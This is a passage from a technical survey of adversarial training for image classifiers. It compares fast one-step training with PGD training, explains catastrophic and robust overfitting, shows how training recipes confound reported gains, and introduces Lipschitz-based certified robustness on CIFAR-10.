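Here α is the step size, and clip keeps the perturbation within the radius, as the projection does in PGD. Suppose the radius is 8 brightness levels, the step is 10 levels, and the gradient for a pixel value is positive. If the random start is −5, the perturbation ends at +5. If the start is +3, the step takes it to +13, which is clipped to +8. Each epoch requires two gradient computations per image.

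Wong and colleagues compared the variants on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step of 8/255, zero start | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 |
| One step of 8/255, start from previous batch | 86.02% | 42.37% | 12.2 |
| One step of 8/255, random start | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.3 |
| One step of 10/255, random start | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 |
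| One step of 16/255, random start | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.1 |
| Free (m = 8), as first published | 85.96% | 46.33% | 785 |
| Free (m = 8), DAWNBench techniques | 78.38% | 46.18% | 20.9 |
| Seven-step PGD, as first published | 87.30% | 45.80% | 4,966 |
| Seven-step PGD, DAWNBench techniques | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |

The one-step runs all use the DAWNBench techniques. The two "as first published" rows are not strictly comparable with the rest, because they come from a wider network tested with weaker attacks. Wong and colleagues attacked their own networks with fifty-step PGD from ten random starts. The published figure for PGD training comes from a twenty-step attack with no restarts, and the figure for free training comes from a twenty-step attack with ten restarts. Wong and colleagues measured the 4,966 minutes themselves by running Mądry's public code on their own GPU.

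Wong and colleagues tested on MNIST whether a network trained on one-step attacks is robust or just hard for PGD to attack. They used networks small enough for a program to calculate their exact robustness. At a radius of 0.1, the one-step network was robust on 96.8% of the test images and a PGD-trained one on 96.7%. The exact calculation takes too long for CIFAR-10 networks, so the evidence for their robustness comes only from attacks.

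Tramèr and colleagues had already tried a random start in 2017, with a different random distribution and a step of half the radius. When Wong and colleagues ran that version ten times on MNIST, robust accuracy averaged 34.58% with a standard deviation of 36 points. Their own version averaged 86.21% with a standard deviation of less than one point.

### What saved the time

The drop from 4,966 minutes to 12.2 is a factor of about 408. It breaks down into four parts:

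| Change | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Seven-step training runs for 40 epochs instead of 205 | 5.1 |
| Each seven-step epoch is cheaper (different network, 16-bit arithmetic, other code) | 14 |
| One attack step replaces seven | 4.2 |
| One-step training runs for 30 epochs instead of 40 | 1.3 |

The first two factors multiply to 72, the saving for PGD training when the attack stays the same. The last two multiply to 5.7, the saving from the weaker attack. The triangular schedule accounts for at most the factor of five in the first row, and perhaps less, since nobody had shown that PGD training needed 205 epochs. The largest factor, 14, comes mostly from things other than the schedule or the attack. Half precision probably explains little of it, since it cut the time of one-step training by only 17% in the same paper's ImageNet runs.

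Wong and colleagues describe one-step training as just as effective as PGD training, which is true if its 46.06% robust accuracy is compared with the 45.80% that Mądry and colleagues had published for PGD. When both methods use the DAWNBench techniques, PGD training reaches 50.69%, which is 4.6 points higher, but its clean accuracy is 1.4 points lower. These techniques also improved PGD training by nearly five points over the published result, even though the test was harder. The shorter run may have helped directly, because long runs can reduce robustness on test images, a problem called robust overfitting.

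Wong and colleagues also measured how quickly each method could reach 45% robust accuracy. The triangular schedule fixes the length of a run in advance, so they had to train three networks at each of many run lengths and pick the shortest length that reached the target.

| Method, with DAWNBench techniques | Epochs to 45% | Seconds per epoch | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step, random start | 15 | 25.4 | 6.3 |
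| Free (m = 8) | 80 | 13.1 | 17.4 |
| Seven-step PGD | 10 | 104.9 | 17.5 |

PGD training needed the fewest epochs, so its slow attack added less to the total training time than the time per epoch suggests. Free training gained less from the schedule than the other two methods and lost its advantage over PGD. One-step training was the fastest, but only by a factor of 2.8, and the choice of target favoured it, since seven-step PGD would have been the only method in the comparison to reach a target of 50%. The DAWNBench organisers had found the same problem with their own targets.

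In later tests with AutoAttack, the fast network scored 43.21% on the RobustBench leaderboard, about three points below the 46.06% in the original paper. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, trained five networks with the method and got an average of 42.80%. Drops of two or three points are normal for adversarially trained networks, so the method's robustness at this radius is real.

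### The ImageNet runs

Wong and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet in 15 epochs, which took 12.1 hours on four GPUs. The three techniques from their CIFAR-10 runs were not enough, so they added two more from the top DAWNBench entries for ImageNet. They removed weight decay from the batch-normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside the network. They also used progressive resizing, training for six epochs on 160-pixel images, six on 352-pixel images, and three on whole images. The peak learning rate was lower in the second and third phases.

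| Method and radius | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step, 2/255 | 60.90% | 43.43% | 12.1 |
| Free (m = 4), 2/255 | 64.37% | 43.28% | 52.2 |
| One step, 4/255 | 55.45% | 30.18% | 12.1 |
| Free (m = 4), 4/255 | 60.42% | 31.08% | 52.2 |

One-step training was four times faster than free training and about as robust, but its clean accuracy was 3.5 points lower at the smaller radius and 5 points lower at the larger. Half precision alone would have cut free training to 38.8 hours. When Wong and colleagues used the whole fast recipe for free training at 4/255, with the same computation as one-step training, robust accuracy was about 27% to 28%. They warn that this comparison is unfair to free training, because they had tuned the recipe for the one-step method and a second search on ImageNet would have taken too much computation.

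The table has no row for multi-step PGD, but other groups have compared it with single-step training. At 2/255, using a single step loses almost no robustness. *Distributed Adversarial Training to Robustify Deep Neural Networks at Scale* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2022) compared one-step and four-step PGD training on the same 30-epoch step schedule. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 37.18% with one step and 37.46% with four, although clean accuracy was 3.7 points lower with one step. At 4/255, the single step looks worse. Shafahi's two-step PGD network, also a ResNet-50, was about six points more accurate under attack than Wong's one-step network, but it was trained for far longer.

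### Catastrophic overfitting

Two rows of the CIFAR-10 table end at 0.00%, one for one-step training from a zero start and the other for training from a random start with a step of 16/255. Wong and colleagues found that these networks become robust at first, but then, within a couple of epochs, their accuracy under PGD drops to zero while their accuracy under FGSM improves. They called this catastrophic overfitting. Unlike robust overfitting, which is gradual and leaves the network robust on its training images, catastrophic overfitting removes robustness on the training images too.

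A program can detect the collapse with little computation by running five-step PGD on one batch of training images after each epoch, and can then stop the run. This yields a network with 38.86% robust accuracy from the zero-start run and one with 40.38% from the large-step run. Both have a clean accuracy of only about 71% because training stopped so early.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion followed one collapse in detail. In a zero-start run at 8/255, it came at about epoch 23. Accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, and accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. To explain this they measured gradient alignment, the average over images of

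cos( ∇ₓ L(θ, x, y), ∇ₓ L(θ, x + η, y) )

where η is a random change within the radius. The cosine is 1 if the gradient points in the same direction at both places, and 0 if the two directions are unrelated. FGSM finds the worst allowed change exactly when the gradient is constant throughout the radius, since a step in its direction is then right all the way. Alignment was 0.95 just before the collapse and 0.05 just after it. From then on, the gradient at the original image gave almost no information about the loss a few brightness levels away. FGSM was pointing in useless directions, and training on its examples no longer taught the network anything about the real worst case.

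The collapse can happen even in a small network. Andriushchenko and Flammarion produced it in a network with a single layer of four filters and traced it to one filter, which had become an edge detector that strongly amplifies small noise. When they set that filter to zero, gradient alignment rose from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not find such a filter in deep networks.

### Whether a random start prevents the collapse

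Wong and colleagues thought that the random start worked by adding variety. From a zero start, FGSM moves every pixel value by the full radius, so the network never trains on smaller changes. A step of 16/255 has the same effect even with a random start, because it moves every value to one end of the range.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this explanation by removing the variety from PGD training. They ran ten-step PGD, then pushed every value of the change to each image out to plus or minus the full radius. Variety proved unnecessary, since none of the networks collapsed and they kept 50.64% accuracy under attack, compared with 50.48% for normal PGD training.

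They argue that the random start helps because it makes the changes shorter. If a is the step size divided by the radius, the root-mean-square change per pixel value is

ε · √( −a³/6 + a²/2 + 1/3 )

A step of 10/255 at a radius of 8/255 gives a = 1.25 and a typical change of 7.1 levels instead of 8. The gradient varies less over a shorter distance, so FGSM makes smaller errors. For a step of 16/255, a is 2 and the formula gives the full 8 levels, which fits the failure in Wong's table. If this account is right, plain FGSM with a slightly smaller step should do as well as FGSM with a random start. With early stopping in both cases, plain FGSM with a zero start and a step of 7/255 reached 45.35%, and the random start reached 45.60%.

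Shortening the change only raises the radius at which training fails. On CIFAR-10, plain FGSM training works up to a radius of 6/255. Adding a random start extends this to 9/255, but at 10/255 robust accuracy falls to zero again. The usual CIFAR-10 radius of 8/255 is just within this range, so the standard test does not show how fragile the method is. The same radius is already too large for SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs that are also 32×32 pixels. On SVHN, one-step training with a random start gave 0.00% accuracy under PGD, compared with 52.08% for ten-step PGD training.

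On ImageNet, Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw no collapse at 2/255 or 4/255 with either start, and the zero start was slightly more robust than the random one at both radii. At 6/255, the random start collapsed within about three epochs and left 0.1% robust accuracy, while the zero start did not collapse and reached 20.6%. The random start is the safer choice on CIFAR-10, so anyone who chose between the two methods there would have picked the one that failed here at 6/255. Andriushchenko and Flammarion lacked the resources to repeat the ImageNet runs, so chance may explain the reversal.

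### GradAlign and its cost

Andriushchenko and Flammarion propose a remedy called GradAlign, which acts on gradient alignment directly. It adds a penalty to the training loss, equal to a constant times one minus the cosine above, so the network pays for letting its gradient change direction within the radius. Their results on CIFAR-10, without early stopping, were:

| Training method | Robust accuracy at 8/255 | Robust accuracy at 16/255 |
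|---|---|---|
| One step, random start | 45.10% | 0.00% |
| Free (m = 8) | 45.90% | 0.00% |
| One step with GradAlign | 47.58% | 28.88% |
| Two-step PGD | 48.43% | 9.92% |
| Ten-step PGD | 50.04% | 33.24% |

GradAlign prevented the collapse in every run at these radii, and further tests found no collapse at radii up to 32/255. Free training scored zero, so the problem is not confined to FGSM. Two-step PGD training at 16/255 collapsed in some runs but not others, with a standard deviation of 14 points.

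GradAlign uses up much of the time that the single step saves. It trains the network to control its own gradients, which requires differentiating through a gradient and makes it about three times slower than plain one-step training. Two-step PGD needs three gradients per image instead of two, so it should be only about 1.5 times slower. At 8/255, it is faster than GradAlign and at least as robust. GradAlign is more useful at larger radii, where two-step PGD becomes unreliable.

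### Longer schedules and CIFAR-100

The short schedule itself protects one-step training from collapse. In *Multi-stage Optimization based Adversarial Training*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2021) trained networks with the random-start method at 8/255 on a 60-epoch triangular schedule, twice as long as in Wong's table. Accuracy under PGD was 0.00% on CIFAR-10 and 0.03% on CIFAR-100. A 200-epoch step schedule also ended in collapse on both datasets. Wong's robust network thus depended on stopping after 30 epochs or fewer, as well as on the random start. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that the triangular schedule can also act as a hidden form of early stopping for two-step PGD.

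Tests on CIFAR-100 also showed that a remedy that had worked on CIFAR-10 could fail. Kim, Lee and Lee had proposed trying several lengths of the FGSM change and training on the shortest one that fools the network. In Wang and colleagues' tests with the 60-epoch triangular schedule, this gave 38.39% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 but 0.03% on CIFAR-100. GradAlign worked on both, with 44.73% and 23.78%. CIFAR-100 has more classes and only 500 training images per class, compared with 5,000 in CIFAR-10, and Wang and colleagues suspect that this combination makes a collapse more likely. They recommend testing remedies on CIFAR-100, which takes little extra work because the two datasets have the same number of images of the same size.

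As a remedy, Wang and colleagues propose mixing attacks of different strengths. Training rotates through an epoch on unattacked images, an epoch on one-step attacks and an epoch on multi-step attacks, and the strongest version increases the number of attack steps during training. On CIFAR-10, this version took 183 minutes and scored 45.68% under AutoAttack, while seven-step PGD training took 464 minutes and scored 46.88%.

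### Work from 2025 and 2026

Catastrophic overfitting still affects fast training, and *SORA* (2026) and other recent papers add to a long list of remedies. *SORA* groups these by strategy. Some add more noise to the images before the attack step. Others adapt the step size during training, and a 2025 method sets it separately for each image, based on how similar the random noise is to the gradient direction. A third group penalises unusual adversarial examples, and a fourth starts the attack from changes that worked earlier in training. *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) proposes a common framework for comparing the many competing methods fairly.

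*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) offers a new explanation of the collapse, based on features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. A network trained with one-step attacks learns these features at first, then forgets almost all of them when it collapses.

*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a network give a particular answer whenever a trigger pattern appears in the input. In this view, the network overfits to the one-step attack as if it were a trigger. One of Wang and colleagues' results fits this view well. Their collapsed random-start network correctly classified 78.58% of unaltered CIFAR-10 test images, but 99.62% of the same images after an FGSM attack. The attacker uses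 the correct label to compute the change to each image, so the change carries information about the label, which the network seems to have learned to use.

*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) attributes catastrophic overfitting to drift in the network's weights that does not show up in the training loss. These accounts describe different parts of the same event, and all of them could be true along with the loss of gradient alignment.

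### Large batches

The triangular schedule can work poorly when researchers spread training over many machines. Each machine processes part of a batch, so more machines usually mean larger batches and fewer updates per epoch. Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with Wong's one-step method and the triangular schedule, and the model did much worse with large batches than with small ones. They explain that the schedule needs a certain number of updates to complete.

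The explanation is plausible because the number of updates in a 30-epoch schedule depends on the batch size. With Wong's batches of 128 images, 30 epochs on CIFAR-10 amount to about 11,700 updates, close to the 10,000 in Smith and Topin's fast runs. With batches of 2,048, 30 epochs would give only about 730 updates in which to raise the learning rate and lower it again.

For distributed training, Zhang and colleagues returned to a step schedule with early stopping and varied the update size by layer. With batches of 3,072 ImageNet images on 36 GPUs, one-step training reached 40.27% accuracy under PGD, compared with 35.03% without the layer-by-layer adjustment. The higher figure was close to the 40.78% reached with batches of 512.

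## Early stopping and hidden settings as rival explanations for reported gains

Wong and colleagues raised the robust accuracy of seven-step PGD training by nearly five points without changing the method. If they had also introduced a new method, readers might have credited it with the gain.

This is confounding: two things change together, and the result gets attributed to one of them. Suppose a paper trains a new method A with recipe r′ and compares it with a published score for an older method B, trained with recipe r. Write R for robust accuracy. The reported gain is then

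R(A, r′) − R(B, r) = [R(A, r′) − R(B, r′)] + [R(B, r′) − R(B, r)]

The first bracket is the effect of the method under the new recipe, and the second is the effect of switching the old method to the new recipe. A paper that copies B's score from an earlier publication reports only the sum. Separating the two effects requires retraining B with recipe r′.

### Robust overfitting

Training length is one of the most important parts of the recipe. In ordinary training, researchers usually train for as long as is practical, because accuracy on test images tends to keep improving or level off. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that longer adversarial training can make a network less robust. They repeated Mądry's CIFAR-10 experiment for 200 epochs, cutting the learning rate tenfold after epochs 100 and 150. Robust accuracy, the share of test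 images that the network classifies correctly under attack, reached 56.8% shortly after the first cut, then fell over the rest of the run to 48.6%.

Meanwhile, robust error on the training images kept falling and clean accuracy rose by half a percentage point, so a researcher who tracked only those two figures would have seen nothing wrong.

Rice and colleagues called this robust overfitting and found it on all four datasets they tried:

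| Dataset and ℓ∞ radius | Best robust accuracy | Robust accuracy at the end | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% | 6.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 8.2 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 6.7 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% | 22.8 points |

The ImageNet figures are the least certain. They come from continuing to train a network that another group had released, and its robust accuracy varied by about nine points over the last five epochs. The effect was smaller for ℓ2 attacks on CIFAR-10, where training to the end lowered robust accuracy by 2.7 points at a radius of 128/255.

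Rice and colleagues trained wide ResNets of many widths, and every one lost robustness late in training. The wider networks were still generally more robust, both at their best and at the end of training.

Because the improvement and the decline both followed the first cut in the learning rate, Rice and colleagues also compared five schedules on an 18-layer ResNet: the step schedule, a staircase of nine small cuts over 500 epochs, a straight-line decline, a cosine and a triangle. The smoother schedules gave smoother curves, but all of them overfitted, and none matched the step schedule's best accuracy of 53.3%. The step schedule's best accuracy also depended on its settings, ranging from 49.0% to 54.0% as they varied the learning rate before or after the first cut.

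The triangular schedule, unlike the others, reached its best point near the end of the run. With one-step training and a 50-epoch triangular schedule, the finished network had 46.8% robust accuracy, about the same as the best point of a 200-epoch run with the step schedule (46.3%). A short triangular run can therefore replace early stopping if its length is right. Rice and colleagues found that too few epochs left the network undertrained and too many brought the overfitting back. Overfitting in Mądry's much longer run probably explains part of the five points that Wong and colleagues gained with PGD training.

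### Early stopping and TRADES

The best-known improvement on PGD training at the time was TRADES, which Hongyang Zhang and colleagues published in 2019. PGD training minimises the loss on attacked images only. TRADES minimises

CE(f(x), y) + β · KL( f(x) ‖ f(x′) )

where f(x) is the network's list of class probabilities for the original image x, and x′ is the attacked image. CE is the cross-entropy loss, which is small when the network gives the correct label y a high probability. KL measures how far the probabilities for the attacked image differ from those for the original. A larger β gives up some clean accuracy for more stable answers.

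The reported robust accuracy of TRADES on CIFAR-10 was 56.6%, more than ten points above the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues had published for PGD training. But the TRADES code ended training after epoch 76, one epoch after the first cut in the learning rate. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end of Mądry's schedule, its robust accuracy fell from 55.9% at its best to 49.4%. They then gave PGD training the same benefit of early stopping by keeping the network from its best epoch. That network reached 57.7% with the architecture and twenty-step attack used in the TRADES paper.

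Rice, Wong and Kolter concluded that early stopping alone could match nearly all the gains that newer algorithms had reported over PGD training. The direct evidence is mainly their comparison with TRADES, which matters because TRADES was among the strongest of those algorithms. The AutoAttack tests by Croce and Hein and a separate benchmark by Chen and Gu also supported this conclusion.

### Choosing when to stop

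Rice and colleagues first chose the best epoch by accuracy on the test images, as many others had done. This makes the score slightly too high. With 10,000 test images, a robust accuracy near 50% has a standard error of half a percentage point, so when many checkpoints (saved copies of the network) are equally good, the top score is often partly due to luck. It is also unfair to compare one method's best checkpoint with another's last.

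The proper way to choose a checkpoint is to set aside some training images as a validation set, pick the checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy on that set, and use the test images only once. Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 images. The checkpoint chosen this way had 53.1% robust accuracy on the test set, compared with 53.3% for the checkpoint chosen on the test set itself, so selecting on the test set inflated the result by only 0.2 points here.

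With 1,000 images, a decline of several points between checkpoints is easy to see. The standard error for a single network's accuracy is about 1.6 points, but every checkpoint is tested on the same images, so much of the sampling error cancels when checkpoints are compared.

### Settings that papers seldom discuss

Early stopping alone could not explain why PGD training matched TRADES, because TRADES had used it too. Even without early stopping, the PGD network that Rice and colleagues trained was more robust than Mądry's. In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) looked for the reason in the published code.

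Pang and colleagues found three small differences between the TRADES code and Rice's code. The TRADES code used a weight decay of 2×10⁻⁴, started its attacks from Gaussian noise, and built them with batch normalisation in "eval" mode, which rescales the network's signals using stored averages. Rice's code used a weight decay of 5×10⁻⁴, started from uniform noise, and used "train" mode, which rescales using the current batch's statistics. They report that robust accuracy can differ by about five points between the two sets of settings.

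Weight decay accounts for most of this. Pang and colleagues trained a 34-layer wide ResNet with PGD and changed nothing else:

| Weight decay | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under ten-step PGD | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1×10⁻⁴ | 85.87% | 49.45% | 46.43% |
| 2×10⁻⁴ | 86.14% | 52.08% | 48.72% |
| 5×10⁻⁴ | 86.07% | 56.60% | 52.19% |

Weight decay hardly changes clean accuracy, so anyone tuning a recipe for clean accuracy, as DAWNBench entrants did, would not notice that it matters here. Networks with low weight decay learned faster at first but began to overfit earlier. The table already uses each network's best checkpoint, so early stopping did not remove the low-decay networks' disadvantage.

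All three values were in common use. Pang and colleagues listed the settings of 21 papers on adversarial training for CIFAR-10. Four papers used the lowest value, nine the middle one and eight the highest. Training length ranged from 30 to 300 epochs, and batch size from 32 to 256 images.

Other settings had effects of very different sizes:

- Switching batch normalisation from train to eval mode raised clean accuracy by about one to two points on six architectures, but changed accuracy under AutoAttack by less than 0.4 points.
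- Replacing the usual optimiser, stochastic gradient descent with momentum, with Adam lowered an 18-layer network from 48.51% to 44.04% under AutoAttack.
- Raising the batch size from 128 to 512 without adjusting the learning rate cost the wide network more than six points under PGD. Raising the learning rate in proportion recovered most of the loss.
- Raising the learning rate gradually over the first 10 to 20 epochs, as the triangular schedule does, made almost no difference when a step schedule followed.

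They also tested a trick that weakens the training attack by ending it early on some images. It raised the 18-layer network's clean accuracy by three to four points but lowered its accuracy under AutoAttack by about two. Accuracy under PGD stayed within a point of the baseline, so the trick looked like a clear improvement when PGD was the only attack used for testing.

Short triangular runs were less sensitive to weight decay. Raising it from 2×10⁻⁴ to 5×10⁻⁴ added 1.1 points for Wong's one-step method in a 15-epoch run and 1.4 points for free training, compared with 3.5 points for PGD training on the long schedule. This may be because a short run ends before much overfitting can occur.

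### How a two-point gain disappears

Suppose a new method scores 50.72% under AutoAttack with a weight decay of 5×10⁻⁴. Its inventors compare it with PGD training on the same architecture, using a score of 48.72% from code with a weight decay of 2×10⁻⁴. They report a gain of two points. Now someone retrains the PGD network with the higher weight decay and gets 52.19%, as Pang and colleagues did. The reported gain splits into

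50.72 − 48.72 = (50.72 − 52.19) + (52.19 − 48.72)

2.00 = −1.47 + 3.47

The recipe added about 3.5 points and the method took away 1.5, so a method with no effect would have had a larger reported gain, 3.47 points.

Training both methods with the same recipe rules out this error, but the comparison can still mislead if the recipe is weak. Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, propose A3, a small module that rescales signals inside the network. They trained networks with and without it for 100 epochs, with the same step schedule and a weight decay of 5×10⁻⁴. A3 raised the accuracy of PGD training under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 from 44.28% to 47.28% on an 18-layer ResNet and from 48.18% to 51.62% on the 34-layer wide ResNet. But Pang and colleagues had reached 48.51% and 52.19% with plain PGD training on the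 same two architectures six years earlier.

Comparisons between papers are rough because their code and other details differ. Still, Gonçalves's baselines have higher clean accuracy and lower robust accuracy than Pang's, as one would expect of networks trained past their best point. If that is the reason, part of A3's gain may come from limiting robust overfitting, which early stopping does without extra training. It is unclear whether A3 would add three points to a baseline that starts at 48.51%. The gain also depends heavily on the attack. On the 18-layer network, it was 9.5 points under twenty-step PGD and 3.0 under AutoAttack.

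### Why robust overfitting happens

Most explanations start from the learning rate. *How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?* (2024) offers an explanation for both the sudden improvement after the learning rate is cut and the slow decline that follows. Training is stable only where the curvature of the loss is below a limit inversely proportional to the learning rate, so a tenfold cut raises the limit tenfold. At first the cut helps, because smaller steps make the parameters jitter less and the curvature is still low. But continued training at the low rate moves the network into ever more sharply curved regions, where even a small jitter raises robust error on new images.

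*Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (2023) explains what the network learns during this decline by describing adversarial training as a game between the attacker and the trainer. After the learning rate falls, the trainer becomes too strong and can fit attacked training images by memorising non-robust features, which are patterns that help to predict the label but that an attacker can easily alter. For example, if attacks on pictures of cats often add faint dog-like patterns, a network that memorises these pictures learns to treat the patterns as signs of a cat, and will then mistake some real dogs for cats. The more often training attacks turned one class into another, the more often the network made the reverse mistake on test images, which fits this explanation. Severe overfitting also occurred with cosine and linear learning rate schedules, starting after about epoch 130.

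On SVHN, Rice and colleagues started training at a learning rate of 0.01, a tenth of the CIFAR-10 value, and the network began to overfit before any cut in the rate. This is some independent evidence that a low learning rate causes the overfitting, and that a cut matters only because it makes the rate low.

The radius also affects overfitting. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* compared radii from 2/255 to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and found much milder overfitting at the smallest. As with catastrophic overfitting, it attributes the decline to the loss of features that several classes share. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) summarises the evidence as pointing to two main factors: sharply curved loss and the memorisation of examples that the network cannot classify robustly. These are compatible, since memorising hard examples may be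 what moves the network into sharply curved regions.

### Weight averaging and extra data

Rice and colleagues tested several standard cures for overfitting on the 18-layer ResNet, tuning the strength of each where it had one:

| Remedy | Best robust accuracy | Robust accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping with a validation set | 53.3% | 53.1% |
| Tuned weight decay | 53.6% | 44.8% |
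| Cutout (blanking out a square of each image) | 53.3% | 51.2% |
| Mixup (blending pairs of images and their labels) | 53.7% | 50.9% |
| 500,000 extra images, labelled by another network | 59.8% | 52.9% |

Only adding the extra images clearly improved on early stopping. Early stopping was still necessary with them, because robust accuracy varied by several points from epoch to epoch late in the run. Many of today's leading CIFAR-10 networks are trained on generated images to get a similar benefit from extra data.

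Weight averaging is cheaper. The program keeps a second copy of the network's parameters and, after each update, moves it slightly towards the current ones:

average ← 0.9995 × average + 0.0005 × current

With these settings, the averaged weights reflect roughly the last 2,000 updates, or about five epochs on CIFAR-10 with batches of 128. Averaging removes much of the jitter, and many researchers think it also leads to flatter regions of the loss.

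*FastAT Benchmark* shows how much this matters. Its authors, Pan and Yao, trained every method for 100 epochs with the same network, optimiser and learning-rate schedule, and chose checkpoints on a validation set. On CIFAR-10, ten-step and longer PGD attacks and AutoAttack all gave PGD training a much higher score with weight averaging than without it. The AutoAttack scores were:

| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
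|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 44.33% | 21.44% | 17.04% |
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.49% | 26.90% | 19.77% |
| One step, random start (Wong's method) | 43.09% | 21.42% | 16.33% |
| LIET, a one-step method from 2025 | 49.99% | 26.64% | 19.88% |

Of the benchmark's 19 fast methods, 15 beat PGD training without weight averaging on CIFAR-10, one of them by just 0.01 points, but none beat PGD training with weight averaging. The fast methods used weight averaging themselves, so their gain over plain PGD training comes largely from the averaging. They are still faster, with LIET taking 43 minutes compared with 117 for PGD training with averaging.

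The plain PGD score of 44.33% is also about four points below the 48.51% that Pang and colleagues got with the same kind of network and weight decay. One important difference is that Pan and Yao raised and lowered the learning rate once, while Pang and colleagues used a step schedule. Rice found that smooth schedules reach a lower peak robust accuracy, which may account for some of the gap.

### Gains that survive an equal recipe

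Some new methods do improve robustness when the baseline gets the same recipe, and TRADES is the best-documented case. Rice's comparison had in fact put it at a disadvantage, because PGD training used a weight decay of 5×10⁻⁴ and TRADES used 2×10⁻⁴. Pang and colleagues retrained TRADES with the higher value, and the result beat the best earlier networks on the AutoAttack leaderboard that had trained without extra data. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, with batch normalisation in train mode:

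| Network and weight decay | PGD training | TRADES | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34-layer wide ResNet, 2×10⁻⁴ | 48.72% | 50.94% | 2.2 points |
| 34-layer wide ResNet, 5×10⁻⁴ | 52.19% | 53.83% | 1.6 points |
| The same at double width, 5×10⁻⁴ | 53.26% | 54.22% | 1.0 point |

The gain is real but much smaller than the ten points in the original figures, and it came with a drop of one to two points in clean accuracy at the higher weight decay. The gain also shrank when the recipe improved and when the network was wider.

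A larger study, *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), found the opposite trend with size. It fine-tuned 40 networks pretrained on large image collections on six smaller datasets, using PGD-style training or TRADES, for 1,440 configurations in all. TRADES did better overall, most clearly in the largest networks, which had 80 to 90 million parameters. The settings were quite different, since these networks were pretrained and the study averaged results over several kinds of attack and image corruption, but both studies found TRADES ahead.

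The *Guide* also optimised the training settings separately for each configuration. It describes this as an improvement on earlier benchmarks, which used one fixed set of settings for every method. Separate tuning avoids favouring the methods that suit a shared recipe, as long as every method gets a similar amount of tuning.

Newer one-step methods also keep much of their lead over Wong's method. In the table from *FastAT Benchmark*, LIET is ahead by 6.9 points on CIFAR-10, 5.2 on CIFAR-100 and 3.6 on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Pan and Yao helped invent LIET, so its results call for some caution, but rival methods such as FGSM-PGI did almost as well. Part of the lead on CIFAR-10 arises because Wong's method is unstable, with scores that varied by more than five points between runs.

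However, a comparison that uses the same recipe for every method on CIFAR-10 may not hold on other datasets. NuAT, which penalises inconsistent predictions near each image, had the highest score of any fast method on CIFAR-10, at 50.10%. With the same recipe, it scored 14.41% on CIFAR-100 and 10.20% on Tiny-ImageNet, well below Wong's method on both. *SORA* reports similar failures when existing fast methods were tried on medical images, even though many of them were tuned for at least as long as the paper's own method. It argues that a fast method loses its purpose if it needs extensive tuning on each new dataset, because one could use PGD instead.

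## Certified robustness from Lipschitz bounds on CIFAR-10

The training recipe affects certified accuracy as well as robust accuracy. Networks with a known Lipschitz constant show how large the effect is. Their certificates are simple, researchers developed these networks largely on CIFAR-10, and two groups have compared the competing designs under shared recipes.

### From a Lipschitz constant to a certificate

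A network's Lipschitz constant L limits how fast its scores can change. For any two images x and x′,

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖₂ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖₂

where f(x) is the list of class scores and both lengths are Euclidean. If L is 1, an attacker who changes the image by a length of 0.14 can move the list of scores by a length of 0.14 at most.

The margin M is the correct class's score minus the highest score of any other class, and the attacker has to bring it down to zero. His most efficient option is to lower the correct score and raise the rival score by the same amount d. The margin then shrinks by 2d, while the list of scores moves by a length of √(d² + d²) = √2·d. So the margin shrinks by at most √2 times the distance that the scores move, and the prediction is safe if

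M > √2 · L · ε

With L = 1 and the usual radius of 36/255, or about 0.141, the margin between the top two scores must exceed 1.414 × 0.141 ≈ 0.20. Suppose a network is given a picture of a cat and its highest scores are 0.55 for "cat" and 0.30 for "dog". The margin is 0.25, so the prediction is certified up to a radius of 0.25/1.414 ≈ 0.177, or 45/255. If the score for "dog" were 0.40, the margin would be 0.15 and there would be no certificate at 36/255, though the prediction might still be robust at that radius.

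Computing a certificate from a Lipschitz bound takes one pass through the network, whereas *CTBENCH* allowed its verifier 1,000 seconds per image. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a certificate proves only that a prediction is stable. A network that confidently classifies a cat as a dog gets a certificate for that prediction too, so certified accuracy counts only the certified predictions that are correct.

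### Why the layers should be orthogonal

Nearly every standard image classifier has a finite Lipschitz constant, but nobody knows its exact value for a large network. Multiplying the constants of the individual layers gives an upper bound. If each of ten layers can at most double the length of a change, the bound is 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and the margin would have to exceed about 204 instead of 0.20. The true constant is usually far lower, because consecutive layers rarely stretch the same direction most. *LipNeXt* (2026) notes that the product can be loose enough to make the certified radius extremely small.

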